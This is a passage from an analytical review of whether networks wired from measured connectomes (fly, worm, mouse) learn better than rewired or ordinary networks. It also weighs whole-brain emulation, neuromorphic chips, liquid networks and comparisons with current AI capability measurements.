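$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row shows a neuron's inputs and each column its outputs, in the order A, B, C, D. Every row and column still contains a single 1, so each neuron has kept one input and one output. But the two separate pairs have become a ring, A→D→C→B→A. No neuron now receives a connection from the neuron it contacts, and a signal from A can reach all four neurons instead of two.

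The program rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing edge or connect a neuron to itself. It must make enough swaps to destroy the original pattern. Each swap changes two edges, so after $s$ swaps per edge, the share of untouched edges is roughly $e^{-2s}$. One swap for every six edges leaves about 72% untouched, one per edge leaves 14%, and five per edge leave 0.005%.

A stricter control might also keep the connectome's communities. *Complex topological features of reservoirs shape learning performances* (2022) describes three controls of increasing detail for connectomes from worms to humans:

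| Control | What it keeps | What it scrambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | The number of neurons and edges | All other structure |
| Degree-preserving | Those numbers, and how many inputs and outputs neurons have | Partners, two-way connections, communities, routes |
| Block model | How densely groups of neurons connect within and between themselves | The connections inside each group |

The training has to match as well. Both networks need starting weights drawn the same way, the same examples, the same number of updates, and inputs and outputs attached to equivalent neurons. Tuning is easy to overlook. If researchers choose the learning rate that suits the connectome and reuse it for the control, they give the connectome an advantage that has nothing to do with wiring.

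### A larval connectome for images and chess

The best-known demonstration has no rewired control. Yu and colleagues built a reservoir from the larval fly's connectome and called it a Biological Processing Unit (BPU). It identified 98% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test and 58% of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Their comparison network, which had the same number of trained weights but a fixed middle layer of random weights in place of the connectome, scored 97% and 52%.

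The connectome in this comparison is sparse and recurrent, while the random layer is neither, so the extra six points on CIFAR-10 could come from loops or sparsity rather than anything specific to a larva. Yu and colleagues also enlarged the network to as much as five times its original size by adding neurons whose connections a block model drew at random from the larva's overall statistics. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising, though four fifths of the neurons in the largest version had artificial wiring. A wholly artificial network of the original size, generated by the same block model, would have been a good control, but the team kept the real connectome in every version.

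In the chess experiments, the parts outside the connectome may contribute even more to performance. With 232,912 trained values, the BPU solved 59% of puzzles after training on 10,000 games and 63% after a million. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the full sequence of moves. According to the abstract, the accuracy with 10,000 games was nearly ten times that of transformers, the design behind today's language models. But the BPU received each position through a trained network that represents the board as a graph, with an edge for every potential move and labels showing which moves are legal and which capture a piece. This encoder therefore supplied much of what a transformer has to learn from a text description of the board.

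A version with about 2 million values also beat a transformer of equal size. With a standard chess search that looks six moves ahead, it reached 91.7% and beat a transformer with 9 million values. Nobody ran the same encoder and search with a scrambled connectome, or with none, so we can learn very little about the larva's wiring from the puzzle scores.

### Steering a virtual fly

Jin and colleagues did include a rewired control for FlyGM, their walking controller based on FlyWire. They trained it in two stages. It first learned to imitate an ordinary network that could already control the virtual body, then improved through reinforcement learning. In the main test, the fly had to follow a path at a set speed and rate of turning, and the team measured how far its heading was off, in degrees:

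| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 radians/s | Turning at 7 radians/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome with signs and synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Connectome, all edges equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, all edges equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph, all edges equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
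| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

In the hardest turn, the connectome network had an error of 8.29 degrees and the rewired network had an error of 13.55. But only the connectome network had signs and synapse counts. The rewired network treated every edge as a positive connection of strength 1. The fair comparison is with the connectome network without signs and counts, which had an error of 11.00 degrees. So about half the gap comes from the wiring and half from the signs and counts. In straight walking, nearly all of the gap comes from the wiring.

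A better control, in which each swapped edge kept its sign and synapse count, would have been simple to build because swapped edges keep their source neuron. Jin and colleagues don't state how many swaps they made, but too few would have left the control more like the connectome and made the gap smaller.

Their other tests complicate the result. FlyGM also learns a list of numbers for each neuron, which describes how that neuron responds to input. Without these lists, the connectome with equal edges had an error of 13.23 in the hardest turn, slightly below the rewired network's 13.55. Jin and colleagues take this as more evidence for the wiring, but the difference is well within the variation between runs, so I would not count it for either side. The rewired network also still had its lists, and they would need to be removed from both networks to settle the question.

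The signs themselves are doubtful, because Jin and colleagues, unlike Shiu and colleagues, count glutamate as excitatory. Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues (2025) do the same in *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction*. Fly biology favours treating it as inhibitory. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, for instance, models the fly's glutamate receptors as chloride channels, like those for GABA. Wrong signs cannot explain the gap between 11.00 and 13.55, because neither network used signs, but they change how to interpret the improvement from 11.00 to 8.29. FlyGM steered better even though many of its inhibitory neurons probably had the wrong sign, so the benefit may come from the synapse counts, or from having some negative edges, regardless of which edges are negative.

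### Adding numbers and describing touches

A fly's nervous system evolved to control walking, so its wiring might be expected to suit a walking task. Cho and colleagues, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), trained every edge of MaleCNS on two tasks no fly has faced. They made the rewired versions with five swaps per edge, after which only 0.59% of the original edges were present. By the formula above, almost every edge should have been swapped at least once, so most of that 0.59% are probably connections that later swaps recreated by chance between well-connected neurons.

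The addition task covers all 5,151 sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 100. The network trained on 3,584 of them and was tested on 792 others. If 38 + 45 was in the training set, 45 + 38 could not be in the test. Four training runs with the real wiring scored 97%, 96%, 99% and 79%, an average of 92.77%. Eight runs on three rewired networks averaged 67.93%, with scores between 64% and 72%, all below the lowest score with the real wiring.

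The rewired networks were closer to learning addition than their scores suggest. Their answers were off by 0.404 on average, counting correct answers as zero. They got 32.07% of the sums wrong, so a wrong answer missed by an average of

$$\frac{0.404}{0.3207} \approx 1.3.$$

Most of their mistakes must have been near misses, such as 82 or 84 for 38 + 45. The network was more exact with the real wiring, but it still learned roughly how large a sum should be with the scrambled wiring.

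In the language task, the network receives signals about two events on the fly's legs through 2,837 real leg sensory neurons and describes the events with a 100-word vocabulary. In one example, strong pressure on the right middle leg comes before weak movement on the right front leg. Each test uses a scene, the same scene with the order of events reversed, and a correct description of each. The network rates how well each description fits each scene, and it passes only if both correct pairings get higher ratings than both incorrect ones. The correct pairings take the top two places in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four ratings, so random ratings would pass 16.7% of the time.

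Cho and colleagues tried four choices of which neurons receive the words and which produce the answer. The real wiring averaged 61.59%, compared with 44.17% for four rewired networks, and it led by 12 to 26 points for every choice. For one choice they also trained 20 rewired networks, which scored between 37% and 59%, while the real wiring scored 71%. That is about 3.5 standard deviations above the rewired average, so chance in the rewiring is unlikely to explain the gap.

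However, the 71% result probably overstates the advantage. The team developed its training settings using that choice of neurons, and the connectome's lead was larger there than for the other three choices. If they tuned the settings on the real wiring, the rewired networks were at a disadvantage. The average over all four choices is a better estimate, though the same settings were used throughout and could bias it too.

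The network also learned less than its score of 61.59% might suggest. When the researchers changed one detail of a scene, the network often switched to the right description if the detail was an event's strength or duration, but almost never if it was speed. Its answers did depend on its sensory input, since replacing that input with input from a different scene cut its score from 61% to 19% on a subset of the tests.

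### The study that found no advantage

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, began with an apparent success for the fly and then took it apart. The starting point was Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the motion pathway. The task was to report the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman measured how much larger the error was with altered wiring than with the real wiring:

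| Starting weights | Altered wiring | Extra error after 5 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the connectome | Random graph | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Fresh | Random graph | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Fresh | Degree-preserving | 0.0003 | −0.002 |

In the first comparison, both networks began with values that earlier training had fitted to the real wiring, which gave the real wiring an advantage. With fresh values, the difference in error disappeared, and it stayed near zero when Dhiman repeated the comparison with five rewired networks. The random graph was still somewhat more active than the connectome, but the degree-preserving networks were not. These results are a good reason to avoid unfair starting weights and weak controls, but they are much weaker evidence that the wiring doesn't matter.

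One problem is that Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps, or about one for every six edges. Each swap changes two edges, so at most a third of them changed, and the "rewired" network kept most of the fly's wiring. The small number of swaps can't be the whole explanation, because the fully random graph did just as well as the connectome once both had fresh values.

The bigger problem is that the networks had hardly begun to learn. The correct answer for a direction $\theta$ is the pair of numbers $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A network that always answered $(0, 0)$ would have an average squared error of

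$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta\right) = 0.5$$

whatever the direction. After five updates from fresh values, the error was 0.516 with the real wiring and 0.517 with the rewired versions, so both were doing slightly worse than a network that ignored its input. (This assumes that the error averages the two coordinates, as software normally does. Dhiman's written formula adds them, which would make the benchmark 1.0, but then it would be an odd coincidence for every network to finish so close to 0.5.) A comparison at this stage could not have found an advantage in learning, however large it might later become.

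Dhiman says plainly that the results concern only early training and one task. Next to the other two studies, the disagreement mostly disappears:

| | Jin and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Dhiman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | FlyWire | MaleCNS | Motion pathway |
| Trained values | Input, output and neuron properties | 25.6 million edge strengths | 734 shared values and a small decoder |
| Swaps per edge | Not stated | 5 | 0.17 |
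| Original edges left | Not stated | 0.6% | At least two thirds |
| Length of training | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20 to 100 passes through the sums; 4 million words and symbols | 5 or 10 updates |
| Real wiring better? | Yes | Yes | No difference |

The two studies' results may still conflict. In Dhiman's network, all connections between the same two cell types share one trained strength, and a rewired edge keeps the strength meant for its old partners. Cho and colleagues trained every edge separately. Perhaps measured wiring helps only when training can adjust each connection, or only on some tasks. Training Dhiman's networks for thousands of updates, with five swaps per edge, would take little compute and test whether the results really conflict.

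### Which feature of the wiring helps?

Degree-preserving rewiring destroys many features at once, so even a large gap between the networks doesn't show which one is useful. Cho and colleagues found that rewiring reduced the share of reciprocated edges, those matched by an edge in the opposite direction, from 29.9% to 0.5%. It also shortened the shortest route from the legs' sensory neurons to an output neuron from an average of 2.55 steps to 1.38. Other properties barely changed. In both kinds of network, signals can travel between almost any two neurons, and the routes from the word inputs to the outputs are equally short.

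The longer sensory routes can't explain the result on addition, because that task sends its inputs to randomly chosen neurons rather than specifically to sensory neurons. Reciprocity is a better candidate, since it could matter in both tasks.

One way it might help is by holding on to information. In Cho and colleagues' equations, a neuron with no input loses half its activity at each step. Suppose instead that two equally active neurons excite each other with a strength of 0.8. As long as their activity $h$ is small, each follows

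$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + 0.5 \times 0.8\,h_t = 0.9\,h_t.$$

After ten steps the pair retains 35% of its activity, while a neuron on its own retains 0.1%. The language task requires this kind of memory because the network has to retain earlier sensory input while it processes the question. The addition task needs it less, since the two numbers remain available as input throughout. So memory may be only part of the explanation. The strength of 0.8 is also far larger than a typical starting weight in the network.

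A rewiring that preserves reciprocity would test whether reciprocity explains the connectome's advantage. The program would swap two-way connections as pairs, turning A⇄B and C⇄D into A⇄D and C⇄B. It would swap one-way edges only with each other and reject any swap that created a new two-way pair. Every neuron would keep its number of one-way inputs, one-way outputs and two-way partners. If this network did as well as the connectome, engineers could get the benefit by adding two-way connections to any sparse network, without measuring a connectome. If it did no better than the ordinary rewired networks, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as communities. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that preserve reciprocity, communities or the length of sensory routes, but haven't yet run them.

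*Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (McAllister, Houghton and colleagues, 2026) compared reservoirs based on fly wiring with equally sparse random ones on eight cognitive tasks. The fly-based reservoirs kept working better when neurons were removed or when the overall strength of the connections changed. Theory and simulations showed that an excess of connections from neurons back to themselves was enough to explain this. Such self-connections can't explain the results on addition and language, though, because Cho and colleagues' version of MaleCNS has only 101 of them among 25.6 million edges, and their rewired networks kept every one.

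### Mixed results from reservoirs

Results from reservoirs, whose recurrent weights stay fixed, are less consistent than those from trained networks. One might have expected the connectome to have a larger advantage in reservoirs, because training cannot repair bad wiring there.

The favourable results come largely from one group. Morra and Daley (2022), in *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network*, put wiring from the fly's smell system into a reservoir and compared it with a standard random one. Costi and colleagues object that earlier work on this system gave the connectome and the control different sparsity, which makes the gain hard to interpret. Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2025), in *Connectomes inform function*, report five further experiments. Fly-based reservoirs were better at predicting chaotic signals and at doing several tasks at once. In a reservoir built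 from a zebrafish circuit that responds to visual motion, rewiring disrupted the fish's normal behaviour. In networks based on mammal brain scans, rewiring reduced the ability to do more than one task. The zebrafish map recorded which neurons were active together, not which were connected by synapses, so that experiment doesn't test anatomical wiring.

Costi and colleagues, at the European Space Agency, matched the sparsity and found that the answer depends on how strongly training penalises large output weights. Their reservoirs predicted the path of a small body moving under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. Reservoirs with many outputs tend to overfit, which means that they learn accidents of the training data and do badly on new data. The penalty limits this. With a weak penalty, the fly-based reservoirs overfitted less than random ones, and the difference grew with size. With a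 strong penalty, the full fly version was almost always the worst of the four types tested. Fly wiring seems to have reduced overfitting here, which engineers can already do by increasing the penalty.

They also tested the effects of wiring and weights separately. A reservoir with the fly's weights on random wiring did better than one with random weights on the fly's wiring, at least at larger sizes. Keeping the fly's wiring and weights but shuffling which weight belonged to which connection did as much harm as randomising the wiring. A similar shuffle made no difference in Shakiba and colleagues' mouse-based networks. They then trained the recurrent weights, which may have made up for the mismatch.

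Other studies found no advantage. Brunton and colleagues argued, without testing it, that random connections would have controlled their virtual fly as well as a worm's did. *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks* (Pircher, Pircher and colleagues, 2021) had already provided some support for a simpler version of that claim. The team trained networks based on the male worm's connectome and on human brain scans to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The worm's wiring reached about 93% on the digits, and a plain random graph with the same number of neurons did about as well. A plain random graph is usually a relatively easy control for a connectome to beat, so this is fairly strong evidence that the worm's wiring has no special value for recognising digits.

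*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* reports a similar result for human wiring. The researchers evolved populations of reservoirs, half with connections based on the human brain and half with random ones, for 3,000 generations in six prediction tasks. The best reservoirs of each kind predicted new data equally well. Both kinds were tuned with the same effort, which avoids the bias towards connectomes in less careful studies. However, human brain scans map links between regions rather than neurons, so they lack nearly all the detail of fly connectomes.

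### How hard are these tasks for ordinary networks?

A fly connectome that learns better than a rewired version may still be a poor basis for AI, because engineers already use ordinary networks. Those are the more demanding comparison, and most of the tasks above are easy for them.

The larval connectome reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as Pircher and colleagues got from a simple network with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. On CIFAR-10, the larval connectome reached 58%, while the fully trained network in Shuvaev and colleagues' work on the genomic bottleneck reached 89%.

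Addition up to 100 is easier still. Cho and colleagues feed in each number through 22 channels, enough for a separate channel for every possible digit, including a blank, in the tens and units places. With such a code, a single unit could add perfectly if its weight from each channel were the value of that digit, so that 38 + 45 becomes $30 + 8 + 40 + 5 = 83$. Linear regression would find these weights from a fraction of the training examples. The fly network's design made the problem harder, because only its internal edges could be trained and it had to select one of 101 separate answers.

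For the language task, Cho and colleagues trained an ordinary network with about as many weights as the connectome. It averaged 8.72%, which is worse than guessing. This looks like a failed comparison rather than evidence that the fly's wiring learns better. Ordinary recurrent networks were translating between human languages a decade earlier, so one that couldn't match two scenes to their two descriptions, in a vocabulary of 100 words, almost certainly had unsuitable training settings. It used the same learning rate and schedule as the connectome, with no separate tuning.

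The walking task is a fairer test for ordinary networks, and FlyGM still outperformed one in every condition, even though the ordinary network had more trained values. But the teacher that FlyGM learned to imitate was itself an ordinary network, with four layers of 512 units, so standard methods could already do the task well. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that FlyGM takes longer to compute each step and needs more memory.

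The most interesting advantage claimed over ordinary networks is robustness. Wang and Chen (2026), in *FLYNN*, trained a network with fly wiring to steer a simulated robot by sight. It matched hand-designed networks of similar size in normal conditions, but it kept working when the camera failed completely. The hand-designed networks mostly did not, even after training in which the camera sometimes cut out. McAllister and colleagues found similar robustness in their reservoirs, and it would help a robot more than exact addition would. A comparison with hand-designed networks can't show whether the fly's particular wiring is responsible, since sparse connections or self-connections might be enough. Rewiring the network, retraining it and then switching off the camera would test this.

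## Could connectome simulation lead to capable AI?

The networks in the last section added numbers up to 100, sorted photographs into ten categories and steered a virtual fly. People who hope connectomes will lead to much more capable AI usually have one of three plans.

The most ambitious route from connectome simulation to capable AI is to emulate a large brain. A faithful copy of a human brain would have human abilities even if nobody understood how it worked. Making one would require a complete map of the brain's connections, the parameters that such maps leave out, the rules by which synapses change, and a computer able to run it all. A smaller brain, such as a mouse's, would be easier to emulate, but the emulation would have only a mouse's abilities.

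Another plan is to lay out a network according to a connectome and then train it, as Cho and colleagues did. To matter for AI, the measured wiring would have to outperform both rewired versions and ordinary networks, and keep its advantage at much larger sizes. The most modest plan is to find a useful principle in the brain, build it into an ordinary network and ignore everything else. This needs no emulation, but the principle has to be one that engineers don't already have and that training wouldn't discover anyway.

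### From a fly to a mouse to a human

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the figures needed to estimate the scale of an emulation. The table combines them with the MaleCNS figures. The cost and proofreading rows assume that each neuron takes as much money or work as it does now.

| | Fruit fly (brain and cord) | Mouse brain | Human brain |
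|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,700 | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Volume | 0.054 mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Synapses | 124 million linked | Roughly 200 billion | Up to $10^{15}$ |
| Images at 10 nm resolution | 0.1 petabytes | 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |
| Cost at $100 a neuron | $17 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Proofreading at the MaleCNS rate | 44 person-years | 18,500 person-years | 23 million person-years |
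| Largest share mapped in one piece | All | 0.2% | Under 0.0001% |

A cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ cubes 10 nanometres across. At two bytes per cube, an image of 500 cubic millimetres of mouse brain takes up $10^{18}$ bytes, or an exabyte. Software can compress such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the total to about 8 petabytes.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But $100 is probably too low for a mouse, whose neurons are much larger and have more complicated branches. The proofreading estimate is probably too low as well. In 2019, Motta and colleagues needed 4,000 hours of human work to map a block of mouse cortex measuring 90 by 90 by 60 micrometres. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take nearly two million person-years.

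Proofreading is improving quickly. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) found that a program trained on the MaleCNS team's corrections could deliver 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure for 20% of the cost. *ConnectomeBench* tests whether language models can do some of the proofreading. Another approach gives each neuron its own combination of 18 added proteins, like a barcode, so that software can recognise separated pieces of the same cell. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate in a mouse hippocampus.

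### How much of a mouse has anyone mapped?

The largest mouse map is MICrONS, which supplied the neuron positions for Shakiba and colleagues' networks. It covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, 523 million detected synapses and activity recordings from about 75,000 of the neurons. The map is far from finished, as proofreaders had corrected just over 1,700 axons by January 2025. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) reports about 200,000 proofread neurons in MICrONS, but these cannot all have been proofread to the standard of the fly maps.

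In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, to develop methods for mapping whole mammalian brains. Two of its projects aim to map pieces of mouse brain ten times the size of the one MICrONS mapped. In early 2025, changes in government funding apparently disrupted one of them, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, although the technical work seems to be continuing. The other, led by the Allen Institute in Seattle, plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two 91-beam electron microscopes.

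At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 90 such microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 40 to 50, so they may be assuming faster microscopes. Another possibility is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre this way in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take one microscope about 330 years, or a hundred microscopes a little over three. Unlike electron microscopy, this method can also label many of the molecules that modellers now have to guess.

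### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

Models of this size can already be run. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. According to GeekWire (2025), one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. That is fast for such a detailed model, but simulating learning would still take a long time. If a mouse needs three weeks to learn a task, simulating those weeks at that rate could take 22 months.

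The team built the simulation's wiring from databases of cell types and of the links between brain regions, because nobody has a connectome of the mouse cortex. The model has no plasticity or neuromodulators and only crude sensory input, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* presents it in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, one of the developers, told GeekWire that a model of a monkey brain, with 6 billion neurons, would also fit on Fugaku, but that running a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

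The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland also lacked a map when it modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. It placed neurons in a block of virtual tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density matched measurements. Real neurons connect more selectively. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that in a map of 1,352 neurons from mouse visual cortex, different types of inhibitory cell tended to connect to different excitatory cells. A model wired by closeness alone could have the right number of synapses but send signals to the wrong cells.

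Simpler neuron models need much less computing. With one voltage per neuron, or a few compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 0.1 petaflops, or $10^{14}$ operations a second. A single modern AI chip can run that many, but holding the model's 1–2 terabytes of data would take the memory of four to eight chips. Scaling up by neuron count gives about 120 petaflops and 4,500 to 9,000 chips for a human brain, which large AI companies could easily provide.

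This calculation makes human emulation look easier than it would be, because it ignores the extra synapses of human neurons and the difficulty of passing spikes between thousands of chips. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis in which two of them concluded that even a modestly realistic human-scale model is far beyond today's supercomputers. Whichever estimate is right, nobody has the data to put into such a model.

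### Could Eon emulate a mouse by 2028?

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, The Decoder reported. The plan is achievable if it means simulating 70 million neurons, because the Fugaku team has already simulated 9 million in much more detail. Copying a particular mouse's brain would require a connectome about 450 times the size of MICrONS by early 2028, and current projects are still working towards one ten times its size.

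Zanichelli and colleagues, including Eon's Philip Shiu, set a standard for whole-brain emulation that no existing model of any animal meets. A model must include at least 90% of the neurons, a complete and accurate connectome, connections that can grow and disappear, and several interacting neuromodulators.

Even with a finished map, researchers would still have to find the missing values. The widest recordings of mouse cortex cover about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the brain, at two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to lag behind maps for the foreseeable future. They recommend first learning the rules that predict function from structure in worms, flies and young zebrafish, then applying them to mammals. This plan is sensible, but it makes a faithful mouse simulation by 2028 very unlikely.

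### Chips designed for spikes

Graphics processors, the chips that train most AI, work fastest on large, regular blocks of numbers. A spiking connectome is sparse and irregular, and most of its neurons are silent at any moment. In Shiu and colleagues' sugar experiment, neurons fired on average about once every ten seconds. With steps of 0.1 ms, a typical connection therefore carries a spike in only

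$$0.1 \times 0.0001 = 10^{-5},$$

or one in 100,000, of the steps. Multiplying by the whole connectome matrix at every step would waste nearly all the work.

Neuromorphic chips avoid this by imitating the layout of a brain. Intel's Loihi 2 has many small cores, each with its own memory, and a core sends a message only when one of its neurons spikes. Silent connections need almost no processing, although the cores must still update every neuron's voltage at each step.

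Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran Shiu and colleagues' model on 12 of these chips. The main obstacle was memory, because some fly neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, too many to store in the 128 kilobytes that each core has for synapses. The team rounded the weights to at most 512 different values and let all of a neuron's inputs with the same weight share one entry. After that, no neuron needed more than 165 entries.

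They then measured how long it took to simulate one second, at different levels of activity:

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Ordinary simulator | Loihi 2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 82 times |
| 0.5 | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 54 times |
| 5 | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 11 times |
| 40 | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 2.4 times |

Wang and colleagues also report a speed-up of about 350 times for the sugar experiment, but that run used coarser, 1 ms steps. The experiment produces unusually little spiking because the model has no background activity. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from the oxygen a fly's brain consumes that its neurons can average at most about 4 spikes a second, so the row for 5 spikes is a better guide to a whole working brain. At that rate, the chips were 11 times faster and just kept up with real time.

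The team compared Loihi 2 only with ordinary simulation software, so these measurements don't show that it beats a graphics processor. The team also didn't measure energy, though low energy use is the main attraction of such chips. Sharing entries works only while the weights stay fixed. If the network learned, inputs that began with the same weight would soon need different ones, and the connectome might no longer fit.

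### How large would a trained connectome have to be?

Training a connectome avoids the need to copy an animal faithfully, but the fly's connectome is very small by AI standards. MaleCNS has 25.6 million edges, while GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 60 times as many weights. If the whole mouse brain had as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the MICrONS sample, it would contain about 240 billion, slightly more than the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, released in 2020. Researchers would need to map an entire mouse brain to get a network the size of GPT-3, unless they added artificial neurons to a smaller map, as Yu and colleagues did with the larva's.

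A model built from a connectome is also awkward to train. Graphics processors handle its sparse wiring poorly, so an engineer with a fixed budget could train a larger ordinary network instead. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that the more faithful a model is to the connectome, the harder it is to train to match an animal's behaviour or neural recordings. Cowley also thinks a model that has to copy every connection may miss the general principles behind them.

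### What has AI already taken from brains?

Borrowing principles has by far the best record of the three plans, mainly because of convolution. Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to an edge in one place, while others responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of neuron. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network by backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes, and in 2012 a much larger convolutional network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

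This success took half a century. Hubel and Wiesel found the principle by using electrodes to measure what neurons respond to, which a wiring diagram doesn't record. The principle became powerful only when engineers combined it with gradient descent, large image collections and fast chips.

In a more recent example, from 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues steered a car along a road with a neural circuit policy, a worm-inspired controller of 19 neurons and 253 synapses. Its layers were arranged like the worm's, running from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to a motor neuron. The team drew the individual connections at random instead of copying them from the worm, and trained the network by gradient descent. A convolutional network, which contained most of the system's roughly 75,000 trained values, first reduced each camera image to 32 numbers for the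 controller.

The neurons in these controllers are "liquid", meaning that their speed depends on their input. A neuron with activity $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + f\right)x + fA,$$

where $f$ is a trained function of the neuron's input and current activity, and $A$ is a constant. Its effective time constant is $\tau/(1+\tau f)$. If $\tau$ is 20 ms and $f$ is zero, the neuron responds over 20 ms. If strong input raises $f$ to 0.15 per millisecond, the time constant falls to $20/(1+3) = 5$ ms. The network can react quickly to a sudden change and average over noise at other times. In 2023 the same group used liquid networks to fly drones towards targets, and they coped better than other recurrent networks when the surroundings differed from those in training.

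Several of these researchers founded Liquid AI, which now makes small language models for phones and laptops. LFM2, the design it introduced in 2025, has ten blocks of short convolutions and six of attention, the central mechanism of transformers. The worm's influence is hard to find in this design, which the company kept for the models it released in January 2026. Liquid networks remain useful for small controllers, but their inventors returned to mostly standard components when they scaled up.

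### Trained networks in late 2026

Networks trained by gradient descent are so far ahead of connectome models that few tests suit both. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

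The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if they are 2.3 times too long, the models METR tested are still far more capable than a network that adds numbers up to 100.

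Trained networks still have clear weaknesses. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. The wiring of a fly or a worm seems unlikely to help with these weaknesses.

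### What could biology still offer?

The strongest argument for biology is energy. A resting fly's brain uses about 160 picomoles of oxygen a minute. At 450 kilojoules per mole, that comes to

$$\frac{160\times10^{-12} \times 450{,}000}{60} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ watts},$$

while a single AI chip draws around a kilowatt, nearly a billion times as much. A fly finds food, avoids being swatted and courts mates on that power. But the saving comes largely from living cells, and copying their connections onto a chip doesn't copy it. Fugaku, which ran the mouse cortex at a thirty-second of its natural speed, draws about 30 megawatts. To gain from the brain's efficiency, engineers would need hardware that is sparse and event-driven like Loihi 2, but that can also learn.

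Animals also learn from little data. A ten-year-old has heard about 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions. Part of the child's advantage comes from evolution, and a connectome should contain some of what evolved. So far, though, the evidence that measured wiring improves learning is limited to flies and small tasks.

The most natural use for a connectome in AI is controlling movement. A fly walks and flies with fewer than 170,000 neurons, and Jin and colleagues' walking controller outperformed an ordinary network. A robot maker might reasonably want a small, robust controller like this, even if it couldn't do other tasks such as writing code. The case that connectomes would help with continual learning is weaker, because most connectome simulations, like most deployed AI models, don't learn during use. Recordings of how synapses change would be more useful for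 that than another connectome.

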